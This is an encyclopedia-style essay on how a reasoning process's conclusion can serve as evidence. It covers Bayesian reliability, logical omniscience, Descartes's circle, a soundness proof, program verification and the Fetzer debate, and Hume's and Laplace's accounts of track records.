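# Whether a reasoner's conclusion is evidence by deduction, by induction or by axiom

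## How a conclusion can serve as evidence

Epistemologists and logicians have long disagreed about how much we learn from knowing that a reasoning process reached a given conclusion. A reasoning process is any procedure, in a mind or a machine, that takes in information and returns a conclusion, such as a clerk adding up a bill or a computer program testing whether a number is prime. People constantly rely on such processes without repeating the work, as when they take the total on a bill as a reason to believe that the items add up to that amount. Their justification may be deductive, if they can prove that the process works, or inductive, if they know that it has worked before, or axiomatic, if they have to start by trusting something. Some philosophers reject the question because they hold that only the reasons behind a conclusion count and that the fact that someone reached it adds nothing.

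### Claim, reasons and output

Suppose a clerk adds a column of forty figures and writes down 8,316. The claim, p, is that the column sums to 8,316. The reasons for p are the figures and the steps of the addition. The output is the fact that this clerk arrived at p after going through the column.

The reasons are enough to establish p without the clerk, since anyone who adds the forty figures correctly will find that they sum to 8,316. The output is the event of the clerk returning a total, and that event alone implies nothing about the sum. Getting from the output to p requires a linking premise, which is that if this clerk returns a total, the total is right, or is right with some stated probability. A manager who has the clerk's slip but has never seen the column has only the output and the linking premise. If she comes to believe that the clerk draws his totals from a hat, the slip no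 longer supports p, although the column's sum hasn't changed.

The strict form of the linking premise allows no errors. It holds only for a process or proof system that logicians call sound, meaning that everything it outputs is true if its starting points are true. Most processes that people rely on are not sound, so for them the premise has to include a probability.

The linking premise is easily mistaken for one of the reasons. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that someone who correctly assesses a set of statistics bases her conclusion on the data, and would not list "I have made no mistake" as part of her evidence. Likewise, the clerk's evidence for his total is the forty figures, and "I added correctly" is not another figure. Still, a report that he had not slept for two days seems to matter to somebody. Epistemologists call the figures first-order evidence, because they bear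 directly on the question, and the report higher-order evidence, because it bears on whether the reasoning was any good. Dorst (2020) points out in *Higher-Order Evidence* that philosophers also use "higher-order evidence" for evidence about which opinions one's evidence supports. A linking premise needs the kind that concerns reliability.

### What 97 per cent accuracy is worth

On the usual probabilistic definition, a fact E is evidence for p if learning E raises the probability of p. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

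P(p | E) = P(E | p) × P(p) ÷ [P(E | p) × P(p) + P(E | not-p) × P(not-p)]

Someone draws a whole number at random from 1 to 7,000,000 and keeps it hidden. One in seven of these numbers is divisible by 7, so the prior probability that the hidden number is divisible by 7, before any evidence, is 1/7, or about 14%. A process then inspects the number. It returns "divisible" for 97% of the multiples of 7 and "not divisible" for 97% of the other numbers. This time it returns "divisible".

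Among 700 such draws, we expect 100 multiples of 7, and the process calls 97 of them "divisible". It also wrongly calls 3% of the other 600 "divisible", which adds 18. The verdict "divisible" is therefore right 97 times out of 115, so it raises the probability that a number is divisible from 14% to about 84%. Anyone who expected 97% has confused the share of multiples that the process calls "divisible" with the share of numbers called "divisible" that are multiples. The verdict "not divisible" is much more reliable, since it comes up 585 times and is wrong only 3 times, or about 0.5%.

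Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, worked out the general theory for algorithms that answer "Yes" or "No" and sometimes err. They call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for a claim if it answers "Yes" with probability at least α when the claim is true and at most β when it is false. A "Yes" then gives the claim a weight of evidence of at least α/(α + β), which is 0.97 for the divisibility process. They warn that this weight is not the probability of the claim, which also depends on the prior. If the process had looked for multiples of 1,000 with the same error rates, a "Yes" would have left the probability at about 3%. When the prior is unknown, one can instead calculate how high it must be for a "Yes" to make the claim probable. If the algorithm is (0.999, 0.001)-reliable, any prior of at least 0.01 gives a final probability of at least 0.9.

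Both numbers are necessary. A process that returns "divisible" for everything identifies every multiple of 7, so its α is 1. But its β is also 1, so its verdict leaves the probability at 1/7. An algorithm with an α of one half and a β of zero misses up to half of the true cases, but its "Yes" is conclusive.

The linking premise for the hidden number is that if the process returns "divisible", there is an 84% probability that the number is divisible. This premise rests on the 1 in 7, which is arithmetic, and on the 97%, which is a claim about the process and needs its own support.

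Someone may have derived the process's reliability from the way it works. One of Halpern and Pucella's examples is a test for prime numbers due to the computer scientist Michael Rabin. The test randomly picks a number smaller than the one being tested and checks a certain condition. No choice meets the condition if the tested number is prime, but at least half do if it is composite. A prime therefore always passes, while a composite passes at most half the time. This is a theorem, so it is known before the test is run. The probability that a composite number passes ten independent tests is at most 1 in 1,024.

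Someone may instead have generalised from past cases that the process is reliable. Suppose she runs it on a thousand multiples of 7 and a thousand other numbers, all of which she has already checked by long division, and counts 970 right answers in each batch. The proportion of past outputs found to be correct is the process's track record. David Hume's appeal to the history of our errors is a similar kind of argument. To apply the record to the next number, she must assume that it resembles the ones she tried.

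The remaining possibility is that people assume the process is reliable without a proof or a track record. This seems careless for a divisibility tester, but less so for memory, since it is hard to see how anyone could check memory without remembering the results of the check. Philosophers who defend such trust speak of entitlement, a right to rely on a source even without evidence or argument that it is reliable.

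Bayes' rule gives 84% whether the 97% came from a theorem, a tally or a decision to trust. The source matters when somebody challenges the 97%.

### Why an output can be news at all

Hiding the number was convenient, but suppose we reveal that it is 5,278. Whether 7 divides 5,278 is not a matter of chance, because 7 times 754 is 5,278, and this was true before anyone checked. What, then, could a probability of 1/7 mean?

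In standard probability theory, a conclusion cannot serve as evidence, because a Bayesian reasoner is assumed to know all the consequences of its beliefs already (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). This idealising assumption is usually called logical omniscience. It follows from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument makes its negation certain. Either way, a perfect Bayesian cannot assign the claim a probability of 1/10, as any sensible person who has not worked out the digit would. *Logical Induction* traces recognition of the problem back at least to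 the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

The assumption rules out learning from computation. A program and its input together imply the output, so an ideal reasoner who knows both gives the output a probability of 1 before the run. If P(E) = 1, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of p unchanged after the reasoner learns E. Halpern and Pucella encounter this problem in their example of Alice, who holds a number in memory and applies Rabin's test to it. In the standard model she already knows whether the number is prime, so she learns nothing about its primality from the test. An ideal reasoner could still learn from a screen that the hardware was faulty, but could not learn any arithmetic from it.

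Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Someone may be unsure what the computer will output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. Probability theory was built for this kind of uncertainty, which thinking cannot reduce. Someone may also know the program and the input but not have had time to work out the output, in which case only more thinking will help.

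Information theory has a parallel difficulty, because its standard measures imply that a deterministic computation cannot meaningfully add information. Yet AlphaZero, which learns chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, ends up with megabytes of learned strategy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mismatch to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For a limited observer, having an algorithm's description is different from having its output. The paper proves a version of this for pseudorandom generators, which are deterministic programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. An observer restricted to feasible computations finds almost the whole string unpredictable, although the seed fixes every bit of it. The paper also reports an experiment in which language models were trained to predict the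 state of a row of 64 cells after 48 rounds of a simple fixed rule. The models soon predicted as well as possible under one rule but made no progress under another that was no more complicated to write down, even though that rule and the starting row completely determined the outcome.

People are in the same position. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to determine the status of the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, which is a logical truth. The student is surely not irrational to be unsure of it at first and to grow surer as each of the four rows comes out true. Pettigrew accounts for this with an idea of Ian Hacking's. The best-known argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible world. If the possible worlds include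 every world that the student has not yet ruled out, by observation or by reasoning, the argument no longer requires certainty about the formula. Completing a truth table rules out worlds, as seeing a goat does, and affects beliefs in the same sort of way. Logical omniscience remains an ideal for agents without limits on computation or storage. Halpern and Pucella treat Alice's case similarly, by letting her consider a world in which her number is composite even if it is prime. A single "Yes" from the test then gives primality a weight of at least 2/3.

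Schwarz objects to these impossible worlds in *Logical omniscience*. He recalls making a chess move that allowed checkmate in two. A friend could explain the blunder step by step, and no step would be new to him. Schwarz can't identify any plausible situation he believed he was in where the move was safe, such as one in which the bishop could not reach its square. He concludes that he had the information but failed to access it. *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) similarly argues that computing turns implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The objection counts against describing the blunder in terms of worlds, but the player still needs just as much help. The friend can give him the reasons by going through the moves. If the friend only says "that loses", he supplies an output, and the player needs a linking premise about how well the friend plays.

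So a limited reasoner has to treat outputs as new information, and in practice mathematicians assign rough probabilities to claims they have not worked out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives each possible value of a very remote digit of pi a probability of about 1/10, while noting that nothing random is happening. Suppose a program is right about such digits 97% of the time, its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong values, and it returns a 7. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the digit is a 7 from 10% to 97%. The same accuracy raised the probability in the multiple-of-7 example only to 84%, because every error about a non-multiple was a false "divisible", whereas only one in nine errors about some other digit comes out as a 7.

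The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's article, gives an example that doesn't involve a machine. You have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and are 50% sure of it. You then learn that with the height set to zero, it gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula would have to pass this check, and you put the chance that yours is wrong and passes anyway at 10%. Your confidence should rise to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%. The new evidence is the result of a calculation, since you already knew the area of the ring. It is harder to say where numbers like the 10% should come from, which the theory of logical induction tries to answer.

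### Trust from outside and trust from within

People often confuse whether an outsider may trust a reasoning process with whether the reasoner may trust it. An accountant who doubts a clerk's total can check it on a calculator, but the clerk can only add the column again. He will probably notice if he dropped a digit the first time. But if he firmly believes that 7 and 8 make 16, he will get the same wrong total again and feel reassured. Epistemologists call this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable.

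The gap is starker in formal systems. Mathematicians working in a stronger theory can often prove that a weaker one is sound, but Löb's theorem sharply limits what a system can prove about the truth of its own theorems. That limit does not imply that nobody has grounds to trust the weaker system.

People can, to some extent, judge their own conclusions as an outsider would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one approach, which is to treat oneself as a measuring instrument and match one's confidence to one's expected reliability. The clerk can look up how many of last year's totals the auditors corrected and assume that today's total has the same chance of being wrong. But to count the corrections and work out the percentage, he has to use the same arithmetic that was in doubt.

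## The deductive answer: a proof about the process

A linking premise is a claim about a process, so someone with a full description of the process may be able to prove the premise. Rabin's test for prime numbers is an example, although the theorem behind it leaves a small chance of error. Such a proof lets people rely on the process before it has ever run, without having to assume that it is reliable. In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes attempted the much more ambitious task of proving that his own mind was reliable.

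### Descartes and the Cartesian circle

Descartes wanted to vindicate what he called clear and distinct perception. He defined a perception as clear when it is present and accessible to an attentive mind, and as distinct when it is also so sharply separated from all others that everything in it is clear (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*). His linking premise was that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true.

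He thought this needed a proof because a powerful creator might have given him a mind that went wrong even about two plus three. He could not doubt the sum while he attended to it, but when he thought about his mind in general, he could wonder whether his feeling of certainty was evidence of truth. This doubt is about the process that produced the belief and doesn't depend on any flaw in the arithmetic.

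The proof has two stages. Descartes first argues that God exists and has every perfection, and that God is therefore no deceiver, because deception always comes from some defect. This seems to imply that God would not let us make mistakes, but we do make them, so Descartes then explains where they come from. The intellect presents an idea and the will accepts or rejects it. People go wrong, through their own fault, when they accept ideas they don't clearly understand. But nobody can help accepting what they perceive clearly and distinctly, so if such a perception were false, the fault would lie with the God who designed the mind. Since God is no deceiver, such perceptions are true.

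The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that this account is circular. We are sure that clear and distinct perceptions are true only because God exists, but we are sure that God exists only because we perceive it clearly and distinctly. We would therefore have to trust such perceptions before we had proved that they deserve it. Nelson and Nolan (2015) note in *Circle, Cartesian* that Descartes's brief and cryptic response has generated a vast literature.

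In his response, included in *The Cartesian Circle*, a selection from the original exchange, Descartes distinguishes between perceiving something clearly now and remembering that one did so earlier. Someone who is following the proof of God's existence needs no guarantee, because the arguments convince them as they go. Later they may remember only that they once proved a conclusion, and knowing that God is no deceiver then gives them a reason to rely on it. Descartes had already told other critics much the same about an atheist who knows geometry. The atheist can be clearly aware that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but Descartes denied that this was true knowledge, because the atheist cannot answer the suggestion that his mind is defective. When a geometer no longer has the reasons in mind and merely remembers having proved a theorem, the theorem is an output, and the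 linking premise is that God is no deceiver.

Scholars generally agree that Descartes did not simply assume his conclusion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long disagreement about how he avoided doing so. On one reading, the premises about God belong to a special class of truths that were never open to doubt. But Descartes said a deceiver could make him get even two plus three wrong, and it is hard to see why that should be more doubtful than the premise in his proof of God that a cause has at least as much reality as its effect. On another reading, everything is open to doubt, and Descartes uses the premises about God only because he can't help accepting them while he attends to them, so he never relies on the rule he is trying to prove. But as soon as his attention wanders, he can doubt the proof of God along with everything else.

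Lex Newman and Alan Nelson proposed in 1999 that Descartes expected meditation to solve this problem. On their reading, enough meditation makes God's existence as obvious as the fact that two is even, and the idea of a deceiving creator stops making sense. Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1970 that Descartes aimed more modestly to show that reason, properly used, gives us no grounds for distrusting it. Frankfurt also thought Descartes understood truth as coherence among beliefs, but withdrew this claim in 1978 because Descartes always explained truth as correspondence with reality.

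These defences may clear Descartes of assuming what he set out to prove, but his argument remains epistemically circular. A defective mind might find its own proof of God just as obvious. An outsider who finds Descartes's proof unconvincing gets no reason from it to trust his perceptions.

### A soundness proof, step by step

Proofs of reliability work much better when the process is simple and someone outside it writes the proof. One example is a small proof system for propositional logic. Its formulas are built from letters that stand for sentences, using ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then"). An assignment makes each letter true or false, and this determines whether each longer formula is true. The formula ¬A is true exactly when A is false, and A → B is false exactly when A is true and B is false.

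The system has three kinds of axiom, in which A, B and C can be any formulas:

- Axiom 1: A → (B → A)
- Axiom 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Axiom 3: (¬B → ¬A) → (A → B)

It has a single rule, modus ponens, which allows us to write down B once we have A and A → B. A proof is a list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from two earlier lines by the rule. The system outputs a formula if that formula is the last line of a proof. Even A → A takes five lines:

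1. A → ((A → A) → A), by axiom 1
2. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)), by axiom 2
3. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A), from lines 1 and 2
4. A → (A → A), by axiom 1
5. A → A, from lines 4 and 3

Someone could follow these instructions without knowing what the symbols mean. To show that every output is true, we first check that no assignment makes an axiom false.

Axiom 1 could be false only if A were true and B → A were false. But B → A is false only when A is false, so this can't happen.

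Axiom 2 could be false only if A → (B → C) and A → B were true while A → C was false. If A → C is false, then A is true and C is false. Since A → B is true, B is also true. But then B → C is false, so A → (B → C) is false, which contradicts the assumption.

Axiom 3 could be false only if ¬B → ¬A were true and A → B were false. In that case A is true and B is false, so ¬B is true and ¬A is false. That makes ¬B → ¬A false, which is again a contradiction.

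The rule also preserves truth. If an assignment makes both A and A → B true, it must make B true, since a true A with a false B would make A → B false.

We argue by induction on the length of the proof. A one-line proof is an axiom, so its last line is true under every assignment. Suppose the same holds for all proofs of up to n lines, and take one with n + 1 lines. If we cut it off at any earlier line, we get a shorter proof, so every earlier line is true under every assignment. The final line is either an axiom or follows from two of those lines by a rule that preserves truth, so it is true under every assignment too. The result therefore holds for proofs of any length.

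Suppose a colleague reports that the system output p but doesn't show us the proof. We can infer that a proof of p exists, so p is true under every assignment, including the one that matches the actual world. The linking premise is now a theorem, so we don't need a track record to support it. In Halpern and Pucella's terms, the system's β is zero. The student who was unsure about ((p → q) → p) → p could accept it from such a report without working through the truth table.

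Every statement entails a logical truth, so when p is a logical truth, "the system output p" entails p even if nobody has proved the system sound. The soundness proof matters because it lets people know that p is true without examining p. The same induction covers premises about the world. If a proof can include lines such as "the door is locked", its last line is true under any assignment that makes those premises true. So "the system derived p from true premises" entails p, even when p is not a logical truth.

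Logicians have proved soundness for much richer systems. Bordg (2026), in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, defines soundness as the property that whatever a theory proves is true in every structure where the theory's axioms hold. Bordg had already proved this for a logic that can express Euclidean geometry, and had a computer check the proof. He contrasts that logic with AlphaGeometry, an AI system that solves olympiad geometry problems at gold-medallist level. The first version's deduction engine applies 75 handwritten rules, including Thales's theorem, and nobody has formally proved the engine sound. AlphaGeometry therefore has an excellent track record but no guarantee that its proofs are correct, and Bordg says human experts often have to review them.

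### Programs, certificates and self-modification

Program verification applies the same method to software. Suppose a program replaces the clerk. It sets a total to zero, goes down the column and adds each figure to the total. We can prove that after k figures, the total equals the sum of the first k. This is true at the start, when k is 0, and each addition keeps it true, so after the fortieth figure the total is the sum of the whole column. If the program outputs 8,316, that is the column's sum. We also need to show that the program stops, which is easy because the column has only forty figures.

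According to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, Alan Turing and John von Neumann each verified a small program by this method long before Robert Floyd generalized it in 1967. McCarthy, a founder of the field, said the goal was to eliminate the need to test programs on individual cases. Programmers would instead work on a proof that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, and a computer could check the proof. *Meanings as programs* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) defines correctness using only the subset relation of ordinary set theory. Roughly, a program is correct if every input-output pair it can produce is among the pairs the specification allows.

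Some processes are too complicated to verify, or come from people nobody trusts. In such cases it may be enough for each answer to come with a certificate, which is evidence that the recipient can check. If a program reports only that 8,633 is not prime, its user needs a linking premise. If it reports that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the user can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, even if the program is full of bugs or the factors were a guess. The user now has first-order evidence and needs to trust only the multiplication, which is much simpler than a search for factors. However, a program's failure to find factors is not a certificate that the number is prime.

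In some logic software, an elaborate program that nobody has to trust produces the evidence, and a small trusted checker validates it. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces this pattern to LCF, a system that Robin Milner described in 1972, and applies it to programs that modify themselves. Such programs have a bad reputation because it is hard to prove anything about a program that can change the rules by which it runs. Amin therefore requires a proof with every change. A person, a language model or a search procedure can propose a change, but a gate admits it only if the proof passes the checker.

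In her main example, the program can rewrite part of its own interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions. Each change needs a proof that it is a conservative extension, which means that it may add new behaviour but must not change existing results. One proposed change makes the interpreter treat a number as an instruction to multiply when it appears where an operation would normally go. The expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, then gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepts this change. Another proposal would double every numerical result. No proof could show that this preserves existing results, so the gate rejects it. By the same kind of induction as before, the interpreter remains a conservative extension of the original after any number of accepted changes. This preserves the original's mistakes as well as its correct results. Amin's system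 can even change the criteria that a gate applies, provided that the change passes another gate one level up. A system that had to prove its own soundness would be limited by Löb's theorem.

### What the proof leaves unproved

A program can provably meet its specification without doing what its user needs. If the manager needed the total after discounts, the adding program would be no use to her, despite the proof that it adds correctly. McCarthy illustrates the problem with a program that controls airport landings. One specification might cover only the program's inputs and outputs, for instance that it clears a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another might require that the planes land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio and whether the pilots obey. A proof of safety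 would need a mathematical theory of all these things, and the theory could be wrong.

The proof also doesn't show that the machine ran the program. McCarthy points out that the hardware can fail, the manual may misdescribe it, and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, may contain errors. The software that checks the proof may be faulty too, and so may any checker used to verify it. McCarthy replies that a widely used checker is a single program, so it deserves a great deal of human scrutiny, and that it can also check a proof of its own correctness. He admits that this isn't conclusive, but thinks a bug is unlikely to take exactly the form that would make a checker wrongly approve itself.

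Finally, the proof relies on a logic. Our argument that modus ponens preserves truth itself used modus ponens, when we applied "if A and A → B are true then B is true" to the lines of a proof. Anyone who seriously doubted the rule would have no reason to accept the argument, just as anyone who doubted clear and distinct perception would have no reason to accept Descartes's. Even someone with no doubts about the rule can misapply it. De Pierris (2005), in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, attributes to Hume the view that the rules of a demonstrative science may be infallible, but that whether we applied them correctly on a given occasion is a matter of fact, so only experience can support the conclusion that we did.

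### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer used the gap between program and machine to argue against the whole project of verifying programs by proof. He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction can establish its properties. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and we can learn how physical systems behave only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

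Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, arguing that researchers in the field did not claim to provide absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had claimed exactly that. The evidence is mixed. Rapaport (2012), in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, quotes Hoare's statement that purely deductive reasoning can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing a program. But Hoare also wrote that our confidence in a fully verified system would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", so he conceded that the electronics might fail. McCarthy, however, did hope to eliminate testing on cases, so Fetzer was criticizing a real position.

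Other critics tried to narrow the gap. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) reports the reply of Bevier, Smith and Young, who observed that verification can extend down to a chip's logic gates. They argued that to deny any relation, at that level, between a physical AND gate and the mathematical function AND is to deny that physical science is possible. They regarded verification as a science that aims at very accurate predictions.

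Barwise thought this gave up too much, and suggested treating verification as applied mathematics. The theorem is about a mathematical model of the computer, and it is certain if the proof is correct. Whether the model fits the actual computer is a separate question that usually needs experimental evidence. Engineers who use geometry to survey a field are in the same position. Barwise considered models of computers better than most, because people designed the machines and know how they work. He worried much more about models of users and their surroundings, since many bugs come from situations the designers never anticipated.

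Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a quicker refutation of the claim that nobody can verify a running program in any sense. A one-line proof shows that every program on every machine meets a specification that is logically true. But such a specification rules nothing out, so it is of no practical interest.

Fetzer put the point more mildly in a 1990 online discussion, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*. He wrote that a correctness proof gives only relative and inconclusive evidence of how a program will perform, and should be one method among several. The computer scientist Ralph Johnson, a participant, objected to the word "inconclusive". He pointed out that nothing, certainly not testing, gives an absolute guarantee of performance, but a proof does let you conclude that the program has no dumb coding errors.

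Fetzer is right that the number on the screen supports a claim about the column only if the machine did what the model describes, and no proof about the program can establish that. But the proof greatly reduces what we have to learn from experience. Instead of evidence that the program adds correctly for columns of every kind, we need evidence only that the compiler and the hardware work, and every other program that runs on them helps to provide it.

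Paulson (2025) holds in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the argument succeeds only against people who would abandon testing altogether. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full correctness proof, still test its speed, the proof's assumptions, and whether the interface is the one they intended. Researchers who tested CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, found bugs only in the parts that the proof didn't cover. Paulson also warns against relying on tests alone. After a brief drive, an experienced driver can predict how a car will handle a steep hill, but software can behave perfectly until it meets one particular input. He compares such software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

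## The inductive answer: a record of past success

Even if the rules of a proof are infallible, somebody may have misapplied them. Hume concluded from this that our trust in any proof has to depend on how often such reasoning has gone right before (*Treatise of Human Nature*, 1739, "Of scepticism with regard to reason").

### Hume's history of our errors

Hume describes reason as "a kind of cause, of which truth is the natural effect". Like other causes, it sometimes fails, because something interferes or because our mental powers are inconstant. Anyone who reaches a conclusion should therefore make a second judgement, about the reasoning behind it, based on a record of when their understanding has misled them and when it has not. The result is a probability, which is higher for people with a better record and for simpler questions.

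He points out that mathematicians behave as if this were so. A mathematician who has just found a proof doesn't fully trust it. His confidence grows each time he goes over the steps, and more when his friends approve, but is complete only when the learned world accepts the result. Merchants don't rely on the certainty of arithmetic either, or even on the skill of their bookkeepers. They arrange their accounts to give more security than that skill alone would. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, records every transaction twice.

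Hume argues that even the easiest sum is only probable. He says that we can shorten a long addition one figure at a time until only two small numbers remain, and that nobody can say at which point probability turns into knowledge. He thinks the two are too different to shade into each other. That isn't obvious, but he doesn't need so strong a premise. A clerk who gets one simple addition in a thousand wrong will hardly ever notice it, but he will add a column of forty figures, which takes 39 additions, without a slip only about 96% of the time.

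Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, attacked the argument in *Reasoning*, one of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He denied that the fallibility of the people who assess a demonstration can reduce it to a probability. He argued that the conclusion follows necessarily if every step is valid, and that one invalid step leaves no proof rather than a weak one. He added that Hume had no right to call the rules infallible, since fallible people discovered them.

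Reid is right about the reasons, but Hume's point still holds as a claim about the output, which is all the manager has. Reid agreed that we should judge with a humble sense of our fallibility, but he thought nobody had ever denied it.

### From a record to a probability

Suppose auditors have checked 100 of the clerk's totals and found 97 of them correct. How confident should the manager be in the next one? The obvious answer is 97%, but the same reasoning would make her certain of a clerk who had been right once out of once. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a more cautious rule in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

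(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For the clerk this is 98/102, or about 96%. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if every total has the same unknown chance of being right, independently of the others, and if every value of that chance was equally likely before the audit. The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A clerk with one success in one trial gets 2/3, and one with 100 successes in 100 trials gets 101/102, or about 99%, so even a long, perfect record doesn't give certainty.

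The manager may reject the assumption that every value was equally likely, perhaps because she knows that few professional clerks are right less than 90% of the time. The choice of starting assumption matters less as the record grows. Deciding which cases belong in the record is harder. Suppose the next column is a long one that the clerk added after five o'clock, and the 100 totals break down as follows.

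| Past totals | Correct | Laplace's estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|
| All columns | 97 of 100 | 96% |
| Short columns | 60 of 60 | 98% |
| Long columns | 37 of 40 | 90% |
| Long columns added after five o'clock | 6 of 8 | 70% |
| The same, in a foreign currency | none yet | 50% |

Every row is true of the same clerk, but the rows give different estimates. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem, because the estimate depends on the class of cases to which we refer the new one. The 50% in the last row reflects only the manager's ignorance, so she shouldn't conclude that the clerk is hopeless with foreign currency. The 70% is doubtful too, because even if the hour made no difference, two or more of the clerk's three errors would fall among those eight late columns about one time in ten.

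In *Second Guessing* (2009), the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush recommends the most specific class whose features we have reason to think relevant and for which we have data. This is sensible, but each added feature that makes the class more like the new case leaves fewer cases in it. The manager also needs some idea of what makes columns hard before she can tell which features are relevant. Hume's remark about the intricacy of the question shows that he saw part of this, but he didn't say how to weigh a close match against a large sample.

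### Thermometers and recalibration

We use other people's beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts, like thermometer readings. The philosopher Roger White asked in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) whether we should treat our own beliefs the same way. Sliwa and Horowitz state the rule this suggests in *Respecting All The Evidence*: my confidence in a conclusion q should equal the reliability I would have expected of myself beforehand.

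White thought of reliability as a propensity. A track record is evidence of reliability but not the same thing, because a good thermometer may have a run of bad luck and a broken one may be right by accident. If we are unsure how reliable a process is, we average the possible values, weighting each by how likely we think it is. Laplace's 96% is an average of this kind. Sliwa and Horowitz object that the rule leaves out whether the evidence actually supports q. Their objection belongs with the view that only the reasons count.

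Roush has a rule that does more with the original reasoning, because it starts from the confidence which that reasoning produced. Let P₀ be someone's degrees of belief before she considers her reliability, P₁ her degrees of belief afterwards, and PR objective probability. Then:

P₁(q) = P₀(q | P₀(q) = x and PR(q | P₀(q) = x) = y) = y

If you are confident of q to degree x, and you believe that q has an objective probability of y when you are that confident, you should change your confidence to y. Roush's example is an eyewitness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If she learns that witnesses who are 95% sure are right 70% of the time, she should lower her confidence to 70%. If she learns instead that such witnesses are underconfident, she should become more confident.

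The argument for the rule uses David Lewis's Principal Principle, which is that our confidence in a claim should match what we take its objective probability to be. The witness believes that she is 95% sure that John did it, and that when she is 95% sure, there is a 70% probability that he did. She should therefore think that there is a 70% probability that John did it, and by Lewis's principle she should be 70% confident that he did.

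Many philosophers have accepted a principle that seems to forbid this. It requires that my confidence in q, given that my confidence in q is x, should be x, which is hard to deny when stated so plainly. Roush accepts the principle for people who know nothing else that bears on their reliability. She thinks people who do have such knowledge should defer to their own beliefs no more than to anyone else's.

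Arithmetic is an awkward case for her rule because the objective probability that forty given figures add up to 8,316 is either 0 or 1, however bad the clerk is. In *Skepticism about Reasoning*, Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) acknowledge this problem and suggest that a more permissive theory of probability, such as Ian Hacking's, might allow the rule to cover logical truths, but they say this needs much more work. The manager doesn't need such a theory if she asks about the slip instead of the sum. Of the last 100 slips, 97 were right, and she wants to know whether this one is too.

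White discusses an uncomfortable consequence of treating ourselves as thermometers, which is that we seem to have no reason to prefer our own conclusion to someone else's unless we already had reason to think ourselves more reliable. Suppose two clerks are each right 96% of the time, their errors are independent, and they get different totals for the same column. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.96 × 0.04, or 3.84%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The chance that both are wrong is 0.16%. So when they disagree, each is about 49% likely to be right. Roush points out that nobody can coherently think two incompatible answers are each more than 50% probable. She concludes that rationality alone doesn't settle what the two should believe and that they need more information, which in this example is the independence of their errors.

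### The regress and Reid's reply

Our estimate of our own reliability, the second judgement, also comes from fallible reasoning, so Hume thought that reason obliges us to make a third judgement about how good the estimate is. Even if this third judgement is favourable, it is only probable, so Hume says it must weaken the original belief a little more. A fourth judgement weakens it again, and so on for ever. He concludes that eventually no belief remains, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*".

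Multiplying the probabilities gives a result like this. If the clerk is 96% sure of his total, and 96% sure at each further level that the level below is in order, the product is 92% after two levels and less than 50% after seventeen. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican (2018) suggests that Hume may have had in mind a message passed down a long line of people, any of whom may garble it. By the end, we can learn nothing from the message about the original event. We don't come to think that the message is false, and Hume likewise expected belief to die out rather than turn into disbelief. Millican argues that zero on Hume's scale of probability corresponds to 50% on ours.

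Hume knew that nobody could live by this argument. He wrote that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that the higher judgements are such a strain that they soon stop affecting us. He used the argument to support his view that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thinking. It can support that view only if it is a good argument, and he said he could find no error in it.

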